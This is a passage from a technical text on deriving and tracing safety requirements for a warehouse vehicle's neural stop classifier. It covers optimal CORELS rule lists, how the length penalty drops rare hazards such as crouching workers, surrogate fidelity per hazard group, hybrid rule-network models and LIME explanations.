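| From 2 m to just under 4 m, no upright person, above 1.5 m/s | stop | Box at 3 m, 2 m/s |
| From 2 m to just under 4 m, no upright person, at most 1.5 m/s | go | Box at 3 m, 0.5 m/s |
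| 4 m or more | go | Box at 6 m, 0.5 m/s |

For each boundary test, the tester also has to set the other columns so that the expected output changes at the threshold. With a box in front of the slow vehicle, the expected output changes from "stop" at 1.99 metres to "go" at 2.00 metres. With a standing worker it is "stop" at both distances, so the same pair of tests would not reveal a misplaced boundary. She can use the standing worker to test the 4-metre boundary. For the speed boundary she can use a box at 3 metres, where the expected output is "go" at 1.5 m/s and "stop" at 1.51 m/s.

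The engineer set all these boundaries before CORELS learned the list. She gave the distance column bands ending at 2 and 4 metres, and CORELS could only choose between them. If the labels change at 2.6 metres, no list can contain that number. Angelino and colleagues also set the age boundaries for the recidivism list in advance, replacing the original data's three age groups, divided at 25 and 45, with finer bands for young people. With the original groups, CORELS could not have produced a rule about 21- and 22-year-olds.

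The trained network's boundary may lie elsewhere, for example at 2.3 metres in good light and 1.7 metres in poor light, and a tester has to try many distances to find it.

### Why the optimal list leaves out the crouching workers

In the invented list, the condition "upright person visible" is false for a crouching worker. Suppose all 40 crouching workers were 2 to 4 metres away and the vehicle was moving slowly each time. The list returns its default, "go", for all of them, which accounts for 40 of its 400 errors.

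The obvious correction is a fourth rule: "if a crouching person is visible, stop". Assume that it corrects all 40 errors and causes no new ones. At λ = 0.01 the scores are:

- without the rule: 0.040 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.070
- with the rule: 0.036 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.076

The list without the rule has the better score, so CORELS cannot return the one that protects the crouching workers.

This follows from a general result that Angelino and colleagues prove. Suppose an optimal list has score R, and one of its rules correctly labels a share a of all training cases. Deleting that rule adds at most a to the error, because in the worst case every case it labelled correctly gets the wrong label. It also makes the list one rule shorter, which lowers the score by λ. The shorter list therefore scores at most R + a − λ. Since R is the lowest possible score, the shorter list must score at least R, so a must be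 at least λ.

With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 situations, every rule in an optimal list must label at least 100 situations correctly. A rule for 40 situations with crouching workers can appear only if λ is 0.004 or less. At exactly 0.004, the lists with and without this rule both score 0.052, and CORELS may return either. At 0.003, the list with the rule has the lower score, 0.048 compared with 0.049, so CORELS returns it.

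A small enough λ allows the rule but does not guarantee it. If the rest of the list already labelled 15 of the 40 workers correctly, the new rule would correct only 25 errors, and λ would have to be below 0.0025.

The engineer may not notice that anything is missing, because before the search starts, Angelino and colleagues remove conditions that hold in fewer cases than this minimum. In the recidivism data, this reduced about 130 conditions to between 121 and 123. At λ = 0.01, "crouching person visible" would be discarded because it holds in only 0.4 percent of the situations. As a simple precaution, the engineer can print the discarded conditions and have the experts review them along with the rule list.

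Rare cases can still get the right label from a broader rule. If the column had recorded any visible person instead of only upright ones, the rule about people closer than 4 metres would have captured all 40 crouching workers. So whether CORELS misses a rare hazard depends on both λ and how the engineers defined the columns.

### Ways to keep rare hazards in the requirements

Choosing a smaller λ is the simplest remedy, but it also admits every other rule that corrects a few dozen errors, including rules that fit chance patterns in the data. The lists get longer and, as Angelino and colleagues observed, less stable. The search also takes longer, as the run times above show. A hazard with only five recorded cases would require λ to be 0.0005 or less. At that setting, a list could easily exceed ten rules, which Angelino and colleagues consider roughly the most that people can interpret.

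Cost weights address the problem more directly. If an error on a crouching worker counts as much as three ordinary errors, the list without the extra rule scores 0.078 and the list with it scores 0.076, so the rule is kept. Any weight above 2.5 has this effect. The published version of CORELS has no cost weights. Angelino and colleagues think it could be extended to include them, but they would first have to prove more general versions of their theorems.

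Copying the rare cases has nearly the same effect and works with the existing program. Three copies of each crouching worker make 120 cases out of 10,080, or about 1.2 percent, which is enough at λ = 0.01. Angelino and colleagues did something similar with the weapon data, drawing extra records at random from the whole of the rarer class. Sampling from a whole class would not help the crouching workers if "stop" is a common label.

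The weight is difficult to choose. A weight of three treats hitting a worker as only three times as bad as stopping for no reason, and few people would agree with that. But if the engineer sets the weight at 1,000 for every situation labelled "stop", misclassifying one of them adds 0.1 to the objective, ten times the penalty for adding a rule. CORELS could then add a rule just for one box that somebody labelled "stop" by mistake.

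Engineers can also write the requirement, "if a person in any posture is closer than 4 metres, stop", by hand from the hazard analysis and put it at the top of the list. The first rule that applies determines the output, so no learned rule can overrule this one. CORELS can then learn the other rules from the situations this one doesn't cover, and the certificate covers only those learned rules. This works regardless of how often the hazard was recorded. Weighting and copying both depend on somebody having already identified crouching workers as a hazard, and by then writing the rule is easier and more reliable than adjusting the data until CORELS finds it.

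### Optimal lists and trees since 2018

Much of the work since 2018 concerns decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions that can branch at every step. A rule list is a one-sided tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey from 2026, also covers newer methods for rule lists. One, from 2021, minimises the total number of elementary conditions instead of the number of rules. Another builds its rules during the search instead of mining them beforehand. This keeps rare conditions from being dropped before the search, although a penalty on length can still exclude them from the result.

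Optimal trees have also become much faster to compute. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and chooses the remaining questions greedily, taking whichever looks best at the moment. It is more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods and loses almost no accuracy. They cite comparisons in which fully greedy trees were 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal ones on average, and up to 10 points less accurate on some data sets. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) emphasises instead that greedy methods often come close to the optimum. For drafting requirements, it matters more which situations a tree gets wrong than whether it loses a point or two of accuracy, since the 40 crouching workers make up only 0.4 points.

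*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) presents an algorithm that works directly with numbers such as distances and chooses the thresholds itself, so they need not be set in advance. It runs at least ten times faster than earlier optimal methods, most of which cannot handle trees more than three questions deep. An engineer could use it to find where the labels change from "stop" to "go" before she settles on 2 metres. A threshold found this way fits the recorded labels better, but it may differ from the network's and may not be a safe distance.

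Other researchers look for all the near-optimal models instead of a single best one. Many different trees or lists often score almost equally well, and together they are called the Rashomon set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to approximate this set for decision trees. With some modifications, the method is guaranteed to find all near-optimal rule lists that use one feature per rule. Users can then choose a model using knowledge that is hard to express in a score. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) introduces an algorithm that produces the trees from best to worst, so reviewers can start before it finishes.

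This could recover the rule for crouching workers. The four-rule list scores 0.076, about 8.6 percent worse than the optimum of 0.070. If the engineer asks for every list within 10 percent of the optimum, the set will include the four-rule list, and she can search it for lists that mention crouching people. A limit of 3 percent, which Heile and colleagues use in one illustration, would exclude the four-rule list. She also has to keep the rare condition in the pool and know what to search for.

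*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner et al., 2026) applies the same idea to models that deal with the highest risks first. In a falling rule list, the estimated risk decreases from each rule to the next. Falling trees extend this to branching questions and need no mined conditions. The paper's algorithm returns all near-optimal trees at once. Earlier programs for falling rule lists returned one model at a time, which made it slow for experts to object and for developers to respond.

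Their results also show that models with almost the same total error can miss very different shares of hazards. On a breast-cancer data set, falling trees had an average error of 7.0 percent and falling rule lists 8.1 percent, but the trees missed 7.5 percent of the positive cases and the lists 22.1 percent. On the Adult income data, the lists missed fewer, 8.9 percent against 20.6 percent. Neither type of model was better on all 21 data sets. In this comparison, each final group of a tree or list had to contain at least 5 percent of the data. For the stop classifier that would be 500 situations, so the crouching workers could not have a group of their own at this setting.

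### Recorded labels and required behaviour

A more basic objection to the proposal, which better algorithms don't resolve, is that a learned list describes what people recorded rather than stating what must hold, as a safety requirement does. The recidivism list describes who faced new charges in one Florida county, and nobody could infer from it whom a judge should release. Angelino and colleagues themselves warn against using CORELS models to make policy, because they are not causal and do not include the costs of true and false positives or of gathering information.

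The objection is weaker for the stop classifier. Its labels are judgements about what the vehicle should do, so a rule list learned from them summarises how people think the vehicle should behave. This can be useful where people know the right answer but have never written it down. An experienced driver may stop in situations she would not have thought to mention in an interview, and a rule may reveal them.

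But the labels can be consistently wrong. Suppose the people who labelled the situations used 2 metres as a rule of thumb, although a loaded vehicle needs 3 metres to brake. CORELS would reproduce the 2-metre threshold with few errors and certify the list as optimal. Everything derived from the list, including the boundary tests, would contain the same mistake, and a network trained on the same labels could pass all of those tests. Only a source outside the data, such as a measurement of the braking distance, would reveal the problem.

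Each rule also predicts the majority label of the situations it captures, so a rule that captures 900 labelled "go" and 100 labelled "stop" predicts "go". That may be the best single answer for a classifier, but it would be a bad requirement if the 100 situations involve people. And if the data contain no worker lying on the floor, no choice of λ or weights can produce a rule for one, because there is no error for the rule to correct. A hazard analysis can include that case even when the data don't.

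The learned list is more useful for checking a hand-written specification than for replacing it. If the specification requires "stop" where the list has "go", the engineer can look up the recorded situations and find out whether the labels are wrong, a column is missing or the case was too rare for the chosen λ. If the list contains a "stop" rule that the specification lacks, she can ask the people who labelled the situations it covers why they wanted the vehicle to stop.

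## Tracing requirements to the trained model

Once experts have reviewed a rule list, it serves as a draft of what the stop classifier should do, but nothing yet links it to the network that will run in the vehicle. No single part of a network implements a requirement, so engineers can only compare how the rules and the network classify the same inputs. A second rule list makes this comparison easier.

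### One list for the labels, another for the network

CORELS learned the list in the previous section from the labels that people gave the 10,000 situations. This label list describes the data. If the engineer runs the network on the same situations, replaces every label with the network's output and runs CORELS again, she gets a network list. The network list is a global surrogate, which means that it imitates the network over all inputs. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations, uses the same method with a decision tree at most three questions deep.

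One list cannot serve both purposes, because a good description of a network can be a poor description of the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. This surrogate accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67 percent of the variation in the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78 percent of their variation, and the network for 87 percent. The figures would differ for rule lists, but they can also match a network closely and still miss what matters for the task.

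Comparing the two lists is the nearest thing to a traceability check. If the label list has a rule about speed and the network list has none, the network may not have learned that requirement. If the network list has a rule about lighting that nobody asked for, that rule resembles code that cannot be traced to a requirement. The engineer has to use the same columns, conditions and λ for both lists, or she can't tell whether a difference comes from the network or from her settings.

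### Measuring fidelity for each hazard

Fidelity is the share of situations in which the surrogate and the network give the same output. Engineers should measure it on situations they did not use to train the network or fit the surrogate. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used half of each data set to train the complex model, 30 percent to fit the surrogates, 10 percent to tune them and 10 percent for the final measurement. With the same split, the stop classifier's final measurement would include only about four crouching workers, so an engineer would have to use cross-validation or record more of these situations. The example below ignores this complication and uses all 10,000 situations.

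Fidelity can vary a lot between groups, so an overall figure is not enough. Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity by sex or race on four data sets. For global surrogates, fidelity for the worst group was up to 13.5 percentage points below the average, and this largest gap was for a network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. Giving every group equal weight when fitting decision trees did not reliably close the gap, and in one case widened it considerably.

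A safety engineer would instead take her groups from the hazard analysis, such as standing workers, crouching workers and people partly hidden by a shelf. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth over regions where the model behaves differently, and advises developers to flag regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

The whole check has four steps:

1. Learn both lists with the same settings and compare them rule by rule.
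2. Measure how often the network list matches the network, overall and for each hazard group.
3. List every situation in which the network disagrees with the reviewed label list.
4. Have experts decide on the right output for each of these situations, and record a missing requirement, a model fault or a labelling fault.

If the network disagrees only with the network list, the list is too crude a surrogate to describe the network in that region, and the engineer has no fault to report.

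### The 40 crouching workers again

Suppose CORELS returns the same list both times, with the three rules from the previous section about distance, upright people and speed. After comparing the lists rule by rule, the engineer might record every requirement as traced. The list agrees with the network in 9,700 of the 10,000 situations, so its overall fidelity is 97 percent.

All 40 crouching workers are among the 300 disagreements, so fidelity for this group is 0 percent. The network returns "stop" for them, but the list returns "go" because CORELS leaves out such rare cases at this λ. The group is too small for this to show in the overall figure. If the list had matched the network for all 40, overall fidelity would have been 97.4 percent.

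In this case the network is right and the requirement is missing. But the same two percentages could result from a list with a rule to stop for any visible person and a network that drives at all 40 workers. Anyone who read that list would believe that the vehicle stops for crouching people. The engineer therefore has to look at the situations themselves.

She can do part of the sorting automatically. The classifier has only two possible outputs, so whenever the list and the network disagree, exactly one of them matches the label. Suppose the network matches the label in 230 of the 300 situations and the list matches it in the other 70. Experts then check whether each label is right.

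| Which output matches the label? | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network's (230 situations) | 200: missing requirement, including the 40 crouching workers | 30: labelling fault, which the network has learned |
| The list's (70 situations) | 55: model fault | 15: labelling fault, which the network has not learned |

For the 40 workers, the engineer adds the requirement to stop for a person in any posture. She sends the 55 model faults back to the network's developers. After correcting the 45 wrong labels, she learns the label list again, and the developers retrain the network.

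This procedure misses cases where the list and the network make the same mistake. The list made 400 errors against the labels, and 230 of them are among the disagreements. In the other 170, the network gives the same output as the list, so they never appear in step 3. She can find them by comparing both outputs with the labels, but if the label is also wrong, nothing in the data will reveal the error.

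In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) present a method for testing image networks against requirements of the form "if this condition holds, the component shall do that". They adapt an image generator to training pictures that meet the condition, generate 1,000 new pictures for each requirement, and check the network's output against the requirement. This links each written requirement directly to tests of the trained model, without a rule list in between. The tests exposed failures for 17 of 19 requirements.

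A driving network was required to slow down whenever a red or yellow light controlled the car's lane. It often failed to do so, but the lights in the failing pictures were far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might limit the requirement to lights within 25 metres. A set of portraits contained labelling faults. Ten pictures that people had labelled as showing both glasses and wavy hair failed an automatic check, and five of those labels were wrong. In other portraits the network missed plainly visible glasses, which is a model fault.

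Some of the tests were also faulty. One driving requirement applied only when no vehicle was within 10 metres, but all 30 of the failing images inspected showed a vehicle closer than that. Engineers who test with generated images need a fourth category for such cases.

### Why agreement does not show that the network follows the rules

Even 100 percent fidelity would cover only the situations tested. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* contrasts this with functional equivalence, where the surrogate and the model give the same output for every possible input. Engineers can also require equivalence only for plausible inputs, which would exclude an image of random noise.

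Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is to check that a rule holds for every input. For networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the problem is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute a rule and can be checked quickly, but no known method can quickly confirm every true rule. Engineers may still be able to confirm a rule if the network is small or the rule is simple. The rule must also be written in terms of the network's inputs. It can include "closer than 2 metres", because the distance reading is an input, but not "an upright person is visible", because the network receives the image only as pixels.

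Many different rule lists can also fit the same outputs almost equally well. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, extended CORELS to return every good list instead of only the best one. They applied it to the recidivism data with 64 conditions and at most two rules plus the default. A list only one percentage point less accurate than the best could give 11 percent of the people a different prediction. For 29 percent of the people, at least one of the lists within that one point gave a different prediction from the best list.

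They illustrate this with two lists that have no condition in common. One predicts a new offence for people with a juvenile felony who now face a felony charge, and for people with more than three priors and no juvenile misdemeanours. The other predicts it for men with any juvenile crime and for people aged 18 to 20 without priors. The lists are 62.5 and 60.9 percent accurate, but their predictions differ for almost a third of the people.

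Mata and colleagues found 5,679 lists within nine percentage points of the best, and 23,354 within fifteen. The larger number is less impressive because a list that always predicts "no" is only ten points worse than the best. For decision trees, Heile and colleagues found more than a million near-optimal trees on each of two data sets. On one of the data sets, their method took 35 seconds and an earlier exact method took over 34 hours.

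These lists and trees were fitted to labels, but different lists can also match a network's outputs about equally well. One list with 97 percent fidelity might stop the vehicle when the distance reading is below 2 metres, and another when an object fills more than a third of the image. The network may follow either rule, a mixture of both, or neither. An engineer who has the whole set of good lists can treat a condition that appears in nearly all of them as better supported than one that appears in a few. She can also search the set for the list with the highest fidelity for crouching workers, and test the network on inputs where the lists disagree.

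*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. It intervenes in the model so that only the parts named by a proposed rule keep working normally, then checks whether the rule still matches the output. A rule that only happened to match the intact model will fail. Nobody knows which parts of the stop classifier handle distance, but an engineer can run a simpler version of this test on the inputs. She takes an image of an empty aisle, for which the network returns "go", and changes only the distance reading to 1.2 metres. If the network still returns "go", it does not follow the 2-metre rule in this case, even if it matched the rule in every recorded situation. Because the combination is artificial, a single such result warrants investigation but does not prove a fault.

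### Tools for recording the links

Requirements-management software can store these links but rarely examines the trained model. *TVR* (2025) uses a language model to check links between stakeholder requirements and automotive system requirements. It was 98.87 percent accurate in classifying links as valid or invalid, but it compares only the text of the requirements.

*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes VNVSPEC, an open-source tool. Engineers break a user's requirement down into technical requirements with measurable thresholds and link these to tests or proofs. Each result is recorded as pass, fail or inconclusive.

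Their example is a medical service that must not give a diagnosis from a blurred image. One technical requirement is that a network's blur score stays above 0.35 for every image in a blurred test set, even after any slight change to the image's pixels. A verification program calculates a guaranteed lower limit for each image's score. The requirement passes if this limit is above 0.35 for every image. If the limit is lower for any image, the result is inconclusive, because the calculation may have been too cautious. The requirement fails only if an actual image is found with too low a score. Engineers could record a rule from the network list in the same way, and mark it inconclusive when they have only found agreement on a sample.

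VNVSPEC also has ready-made connections to trained models. In the version that Arief and colleagues describe, these record a pass by default without evaluating the acceptance criteria. A team that forgets to add its own checks would get a complete set of links, but the passes would not show that the model meets the criteria.

### Which links to recheck after retraining

Developers have to revalidate the whole system after retraining, but they don't have to redo all the documentation. Impact analysis determines which links a change affects. Retraining makes anything that depends on the network's weights out of date, while links that depend only on the hazards or the data remain valid until those change. For example, if the developers add 200 images of crouching workers and retrain the stop classifier, both the data and the weights change, but links that depend only on the hazards remain valid.

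| Link or record | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| From hazard to requirement | Keep it, unless the new images reveal another hazard |
| From requirement to label list | Learn the list again and review any changes, because the data have changed |
| From requirement to test inputs and expected outputs | Keep it |
| From test to result | Run every test again |
| From network list to network | Learn the list again and measure fidelity for each hazard group |
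| Sorted disagreements | Keep the missing requirements and labelling faults, recheck the model faults, and sort any new disagreements |
| Proof that the network obeys a rule | Repeat it, because it holds only for the old weights |

A CORELS rule list can change even when the network's behaviour has not, so comparing the old and new networks' lists is not a reliable way to decide whether to skip the remaining steps. For example, crouching workers now appear in 240 of the 10,200 situations, or about 2.4 percent. That is enough at λ = 0.01 that CORELS could add a separate rule for them, even though both networks stop for all crouching workers.

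A list can also stay the same when the network has changed. If it agrees with each network in 97 percent of the original 10,000 situations, it disagrees with each in 300. These need not be the same 300, so the networks may differ in up to 600. Fidelity can also rise while the vehicle becomes more dangerous. If the new network returned "go" for the original 40 crouching workers and otherwise behaved like the old one, it would match the old list in 40 more situations, and fidelity would rise from 97 to 97.4 percent.

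The engineer can avoid these problems by running both networks on the same situations and inspecting every one where their outputs differ. This needs no surrogate, but it still covers only recorded situations.

Arief and colleagues note that Doorstop, an older open-source tool, flags a link as suspect when the item it depends on changes. A team could register each version of the network as such an item, so that retraining flags every test linked to it. VNVSPEC has no such function, and its evidence never expires, so a reused pass from the previous network can count as evidence for the new one.

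### Deploying the rule list itself

If the vehicle ran the rule list instead of the network, the requirement and the implementation would be the same text, and engineers could trace and change it as easily as the four-line program. Cynthia Rudin, who co-developed CORELS, argued in a 2019 essay that developers should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues cite her point that an explanation model without perfect fidelity must be wrong for some inputs. For the stop classifier, those are the 300 inputs on which the rule list and the network disagree, and running the rule list itself would eliminate these disagreements.

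Angelino and colleagues found that their short rule lists predicted recidivism about as accurately as COMPAS. This counters the usual objection that a readable model is less accurate, which they point out people who used COMPAS had implicitly assumed about recidivism. But recidivism data come as a table, with columns such as age and number of priors that already mean something to a judge.

Camera images have no such columns. Mozumder and colleagues describe the difficulty for a driving network that receives images of 900 by 256 pixels. Whether another vehicle is in the same lane depends on the vehicle's type, colour and position, the curve of the road, the state of the lane markings and the light, and they know of no way to express all this in terms of pixels. Another trained model therefore usually fills in a column such as "upright person visible". Mozumder and colleagues trained separate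 classifiers for such conditions. These were right in 94.5 percent of test cases on average, but the one for wavy hair was right in only 70.8 percent, which they attribute to wrong labels.

Deploying the rule list would therefore move the unreadable part of the stop classifier into the person detector. This would still help, because engineers can test a detector that answers one narrow question more easily than a network that makes the whole decision, and the rules about distance and speed would need no detector. But if the detector had learned to recognise only upright people, the vehicle would follow its rules and still drive at a crouching person.

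### Letting rules decide some cases and the network the rest

A hybrid model uses rules for the inputs they handle well and passes the others to a complex model. For the warehouse vehicle, it could look like this:

```
if the nearest object is closer than 2 m:     stop
else if it is 4 m away or more:               go
else:                                         use the network's output
```

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) extends CORELS to learn models in which rules decide some cases and a complex model decides the rest. Developers can learn the rules first, then train the complex model with extra weight on the cases left over. Or they can start with a trained complex model and learn rules that replace it for some inputs, so the rules can correct its mistakes. Either way, developers set a minimum for the share of training cases that the rules decide,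 here called coverage.

Ferry and colleagues print examples from the recidivism data and from a data set that records whether people in Texas have a job.

| Data | Trained first | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Rules | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| Employment | Complex model | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Recidivism | Rules | 3 | 42.7% | 68.1% |

On the employment data and a third data set about income, the rules could handle about 70 percent of the cases without making the hybrid less accurate than the complex model alone. On the recidivism data, the hybrid did slightly better than the complex model. All three data sets are tables, and the complex models were combinations of many decision trees, so these results don't show what share of cases the rules could handle with camera images.

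Ferry and colleagues see an advantage for certification, since engineers might be able to certify the rules that handle most inputs while a committee of experts regularly checks the complex model's decisions on the rest. Such a committee could have wrong loan decisions reversed, but it could not stop the vehicle from hitting a worker, because it would review the decision only afterwards.

Coverage is also an average and can mislead as much as overall fidelity. All 40 crouching workers were between 2 and 4 metres away, so the hybrid above leaves every one of them to the network, even if the rules decide 90 percent of the situations. Learning more rules in the same way would not help, because Ferry and colleagues used only conditions that held in at least 1 percent of the records, and crouching workers make up 0.4 percent.

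The hybrid makes retraining easier. If the developers retrain only the network, the vehicle's response to objects closer than 2 metres or at least 4 metres away stays the same, and the existing test results for those distances remain valid. The engineer only has to compare the old and new networks and repeat every test for the distances in between.

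## Examining single decisions with LIME

A rule list describes how a network treats many situations at once. An engineer who wants to know why the stop classifier returned "go" in one situation needs a method that explains single outputs, such as LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Local" means an explanation applies only near one input, and "model-agnostic" means the method works with any type of model.

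### How LIME builds an explanation

Suppose the stop classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to "stop" for a picture of a standing worker. The engineer wants to know which parts of the picture led to this probability.

People cannot interpret single pixels, so a program first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. Each patch is a component that can be visible or hidden. In the original version of LIME, hiding a patch means painting it grey. Some networks already divide their input into blocks. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* describes removing blocks altogether from the input of one such network, a model for brain scans. In a text, the components are words.

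LIME then creates variants of the picture with different patches hidden. Fifty patches allow more than a quadrillion combinations, so LIME draws a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues chose at random how many patches to keep, and then which ones. Other researchers use other settings. For example, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) describes dividing each picture into up to 150 patches and creating 1,200 variants, with a 70 percent chance of keeping each patch.

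Next, LIME runs the network on every variant and records the score. LIME needs nothing else from the network, so it works with any model, but the many runs make it slow. In 2016, explaining one prediction from Inception, a large image network from Google, took about ten minutes, whereas explaining one from a model of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop.

Variants that resemble the original picture should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight:

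weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ (sigma) determines how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

Finally, LIME fits a surrogate model to the recorded scores. The surrogate is linear, so its prediction is a constant, called the intercept, plus a fixed amount for each visible patch. LIME looks for the surrogate with the smallest value of

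L + Ω, where L = sum over all variants of weight × (network's score − surrogate's score)².

L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the network near the original picture. Ω (omega) is a penalty for complexity, which is zero if the surrogate uses at most K patches, where the user chooses K, and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so LIME first selects K patches with the lasso, a regression method that reduces weak effects to zero, and then calculates their amounts by least squares.

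The explanation consists of these K patches and their amounts. A positive amount counts towards "stop" and a negative one towards "go".

The choice of components limits what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No single patch is responsible for this label, because the tone covers the whole picture. For the same reason, LIME could not properly explain a stop classifier that responded to the overall brightness of the warehouse.

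### A worker with and without a reflective vest

Assume that only two components matter in the worker's picture, his outline and his reflective vest. The network returns 0.9 when both are visible and 0.2 otherwise. With equal weights for all four combinations, the linear fit gives these results:

| Outline | Vest | Network's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 | 0.725 |
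| visible | hidden | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| hidden | visible | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.2 | 0.025 |

The network's average score is 0.55 when the outline is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, so LIME gives the outline a weight of 0.35. The vest gets the same weight, and the intercept is 0.025. The fit accounts for 67% of the variation in the network's scores (R² = 0.67).

Suppose the vehicle stops whenever the score is at least 0.3. For a worker without a vest, the surrogate predicts a score of 0.375, which would stop the vehicle, but the network's actual score is 0.2, so the vehicle drives on.

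The network needs both the outline and the vest, so the outline has no effect without the vest. A linear surrogate cannot represent this because it adds up separate contributions. An engineer who saw only the two amounts of 0.35 might conclude that each feature provides half of the evidence, and that the outline of a worker without a vest still provides its half.

Weighting the variants by distance does not necessarily help. If each hidden component halves a variant's weight, the surrogate still predicts 0.36 for the worker without a vest. The prediction falls below 0.3 only if each hidden component reduces the weight to about a fifth.

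The explanation is still useful because it leads the engineer to ask whether the network can recognise a worker who isn't wearing a vest. She should look at the scores LIME recorded as well as the fitted amounts, because they give part of the answer. The variant with the vest hidden got 0.2. But that variant shows a man with a grey patch on his chest, which no warehouse camera will record, and the network may have reacted to the patch. To find out, she has to run the network on a picture of a worker without a vest.

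An explanation is therefore a hypothesis about the network, and the engineer has to test it on the network itself. *LEMON* (2026), which presents a related method, similarly states that its explanations are not causal claims and recommends combining them with other checks, such as robustness analysis and expert review.

An experiment with watermarks shows how misleading a highlighted feature can be. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one training set, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second set, half of each had one, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92 percent of the time, but only 79 percent when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

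Five explanation methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those trained without one. Clark and colleagues did not test LIME, which measures the effect of hiding a patch and may be less prone to this error. Still, an engineer who sees a bright vest highlighted should consider that it may be highlighted only because it is bright.

### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. People can read such models, so the researchers knew which words each model used. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 percent of these words for both types of model and both sets of reviews. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that a large image network uses, so this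 result doesn't establish how well LIME explains such a network.

Another experiment used a classifier trained to distinguish online discussion group posts about atheism from those about Christianity. It was right for 94.0 percent of the test posts. LIME's explanations included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier's accuracy on these pages was 57.3 percent, only slightly better than guessing.

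They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. This version was less accurate on the test posts, at 88.6 percent, but more accurate on the web pages, at 69.0 percent, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

The researchers showed people without training in machine learning explanations for six posts each and asked them to choose between the two versions of the classifier. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75 percent chose the better one when LIME explained randomly selected posts. More did when an algorithm called submodular pick selected the posts.

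In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, had snow behind them. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without LIME explanations and then with them.

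| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the improvement. The fault was also easy to recognise once LIME had highlighted the snow.

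Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They trained networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three types of explanation helped participants who had no information about possible cues. Among participants who had that information, only one type helped, and only with visible cues. That type measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names in advance.

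This study did not include LIME either, but its result suggests that an engineer should list suspicious cues before she looks at any explanations. For the stop classifier, she can derive much of this list from the hazard analysis by asking how the recorded workers might differ from those the vehicle will meet, such as in clothing, posture and lighting.

### Choosing explanations with submodular pick

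Nobody can study 10,000 explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues developed submodular pick to select a few that represent the whole model.

LIME first has to explain every case. The results go into a table with a row for each case and a column for each component. Each cell contains the amount that LIME gave the component in that case, without its sign. The importance of component j is the square root of the sum of its column:

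I_j = √(|w_1j| + |w_2j| + … + |w_nj|)

The value of a selection is the total importance of all components that have a nonzero amount in at least one selected case. Each component counts only once, so a case that adds no new components adds no value. The algorithm starts with an empty selection and keeps adding the case that increases the value most, until it reaches the number of explanations the user is willing to read. The final selection always has at least 63 percent of the best possible value.

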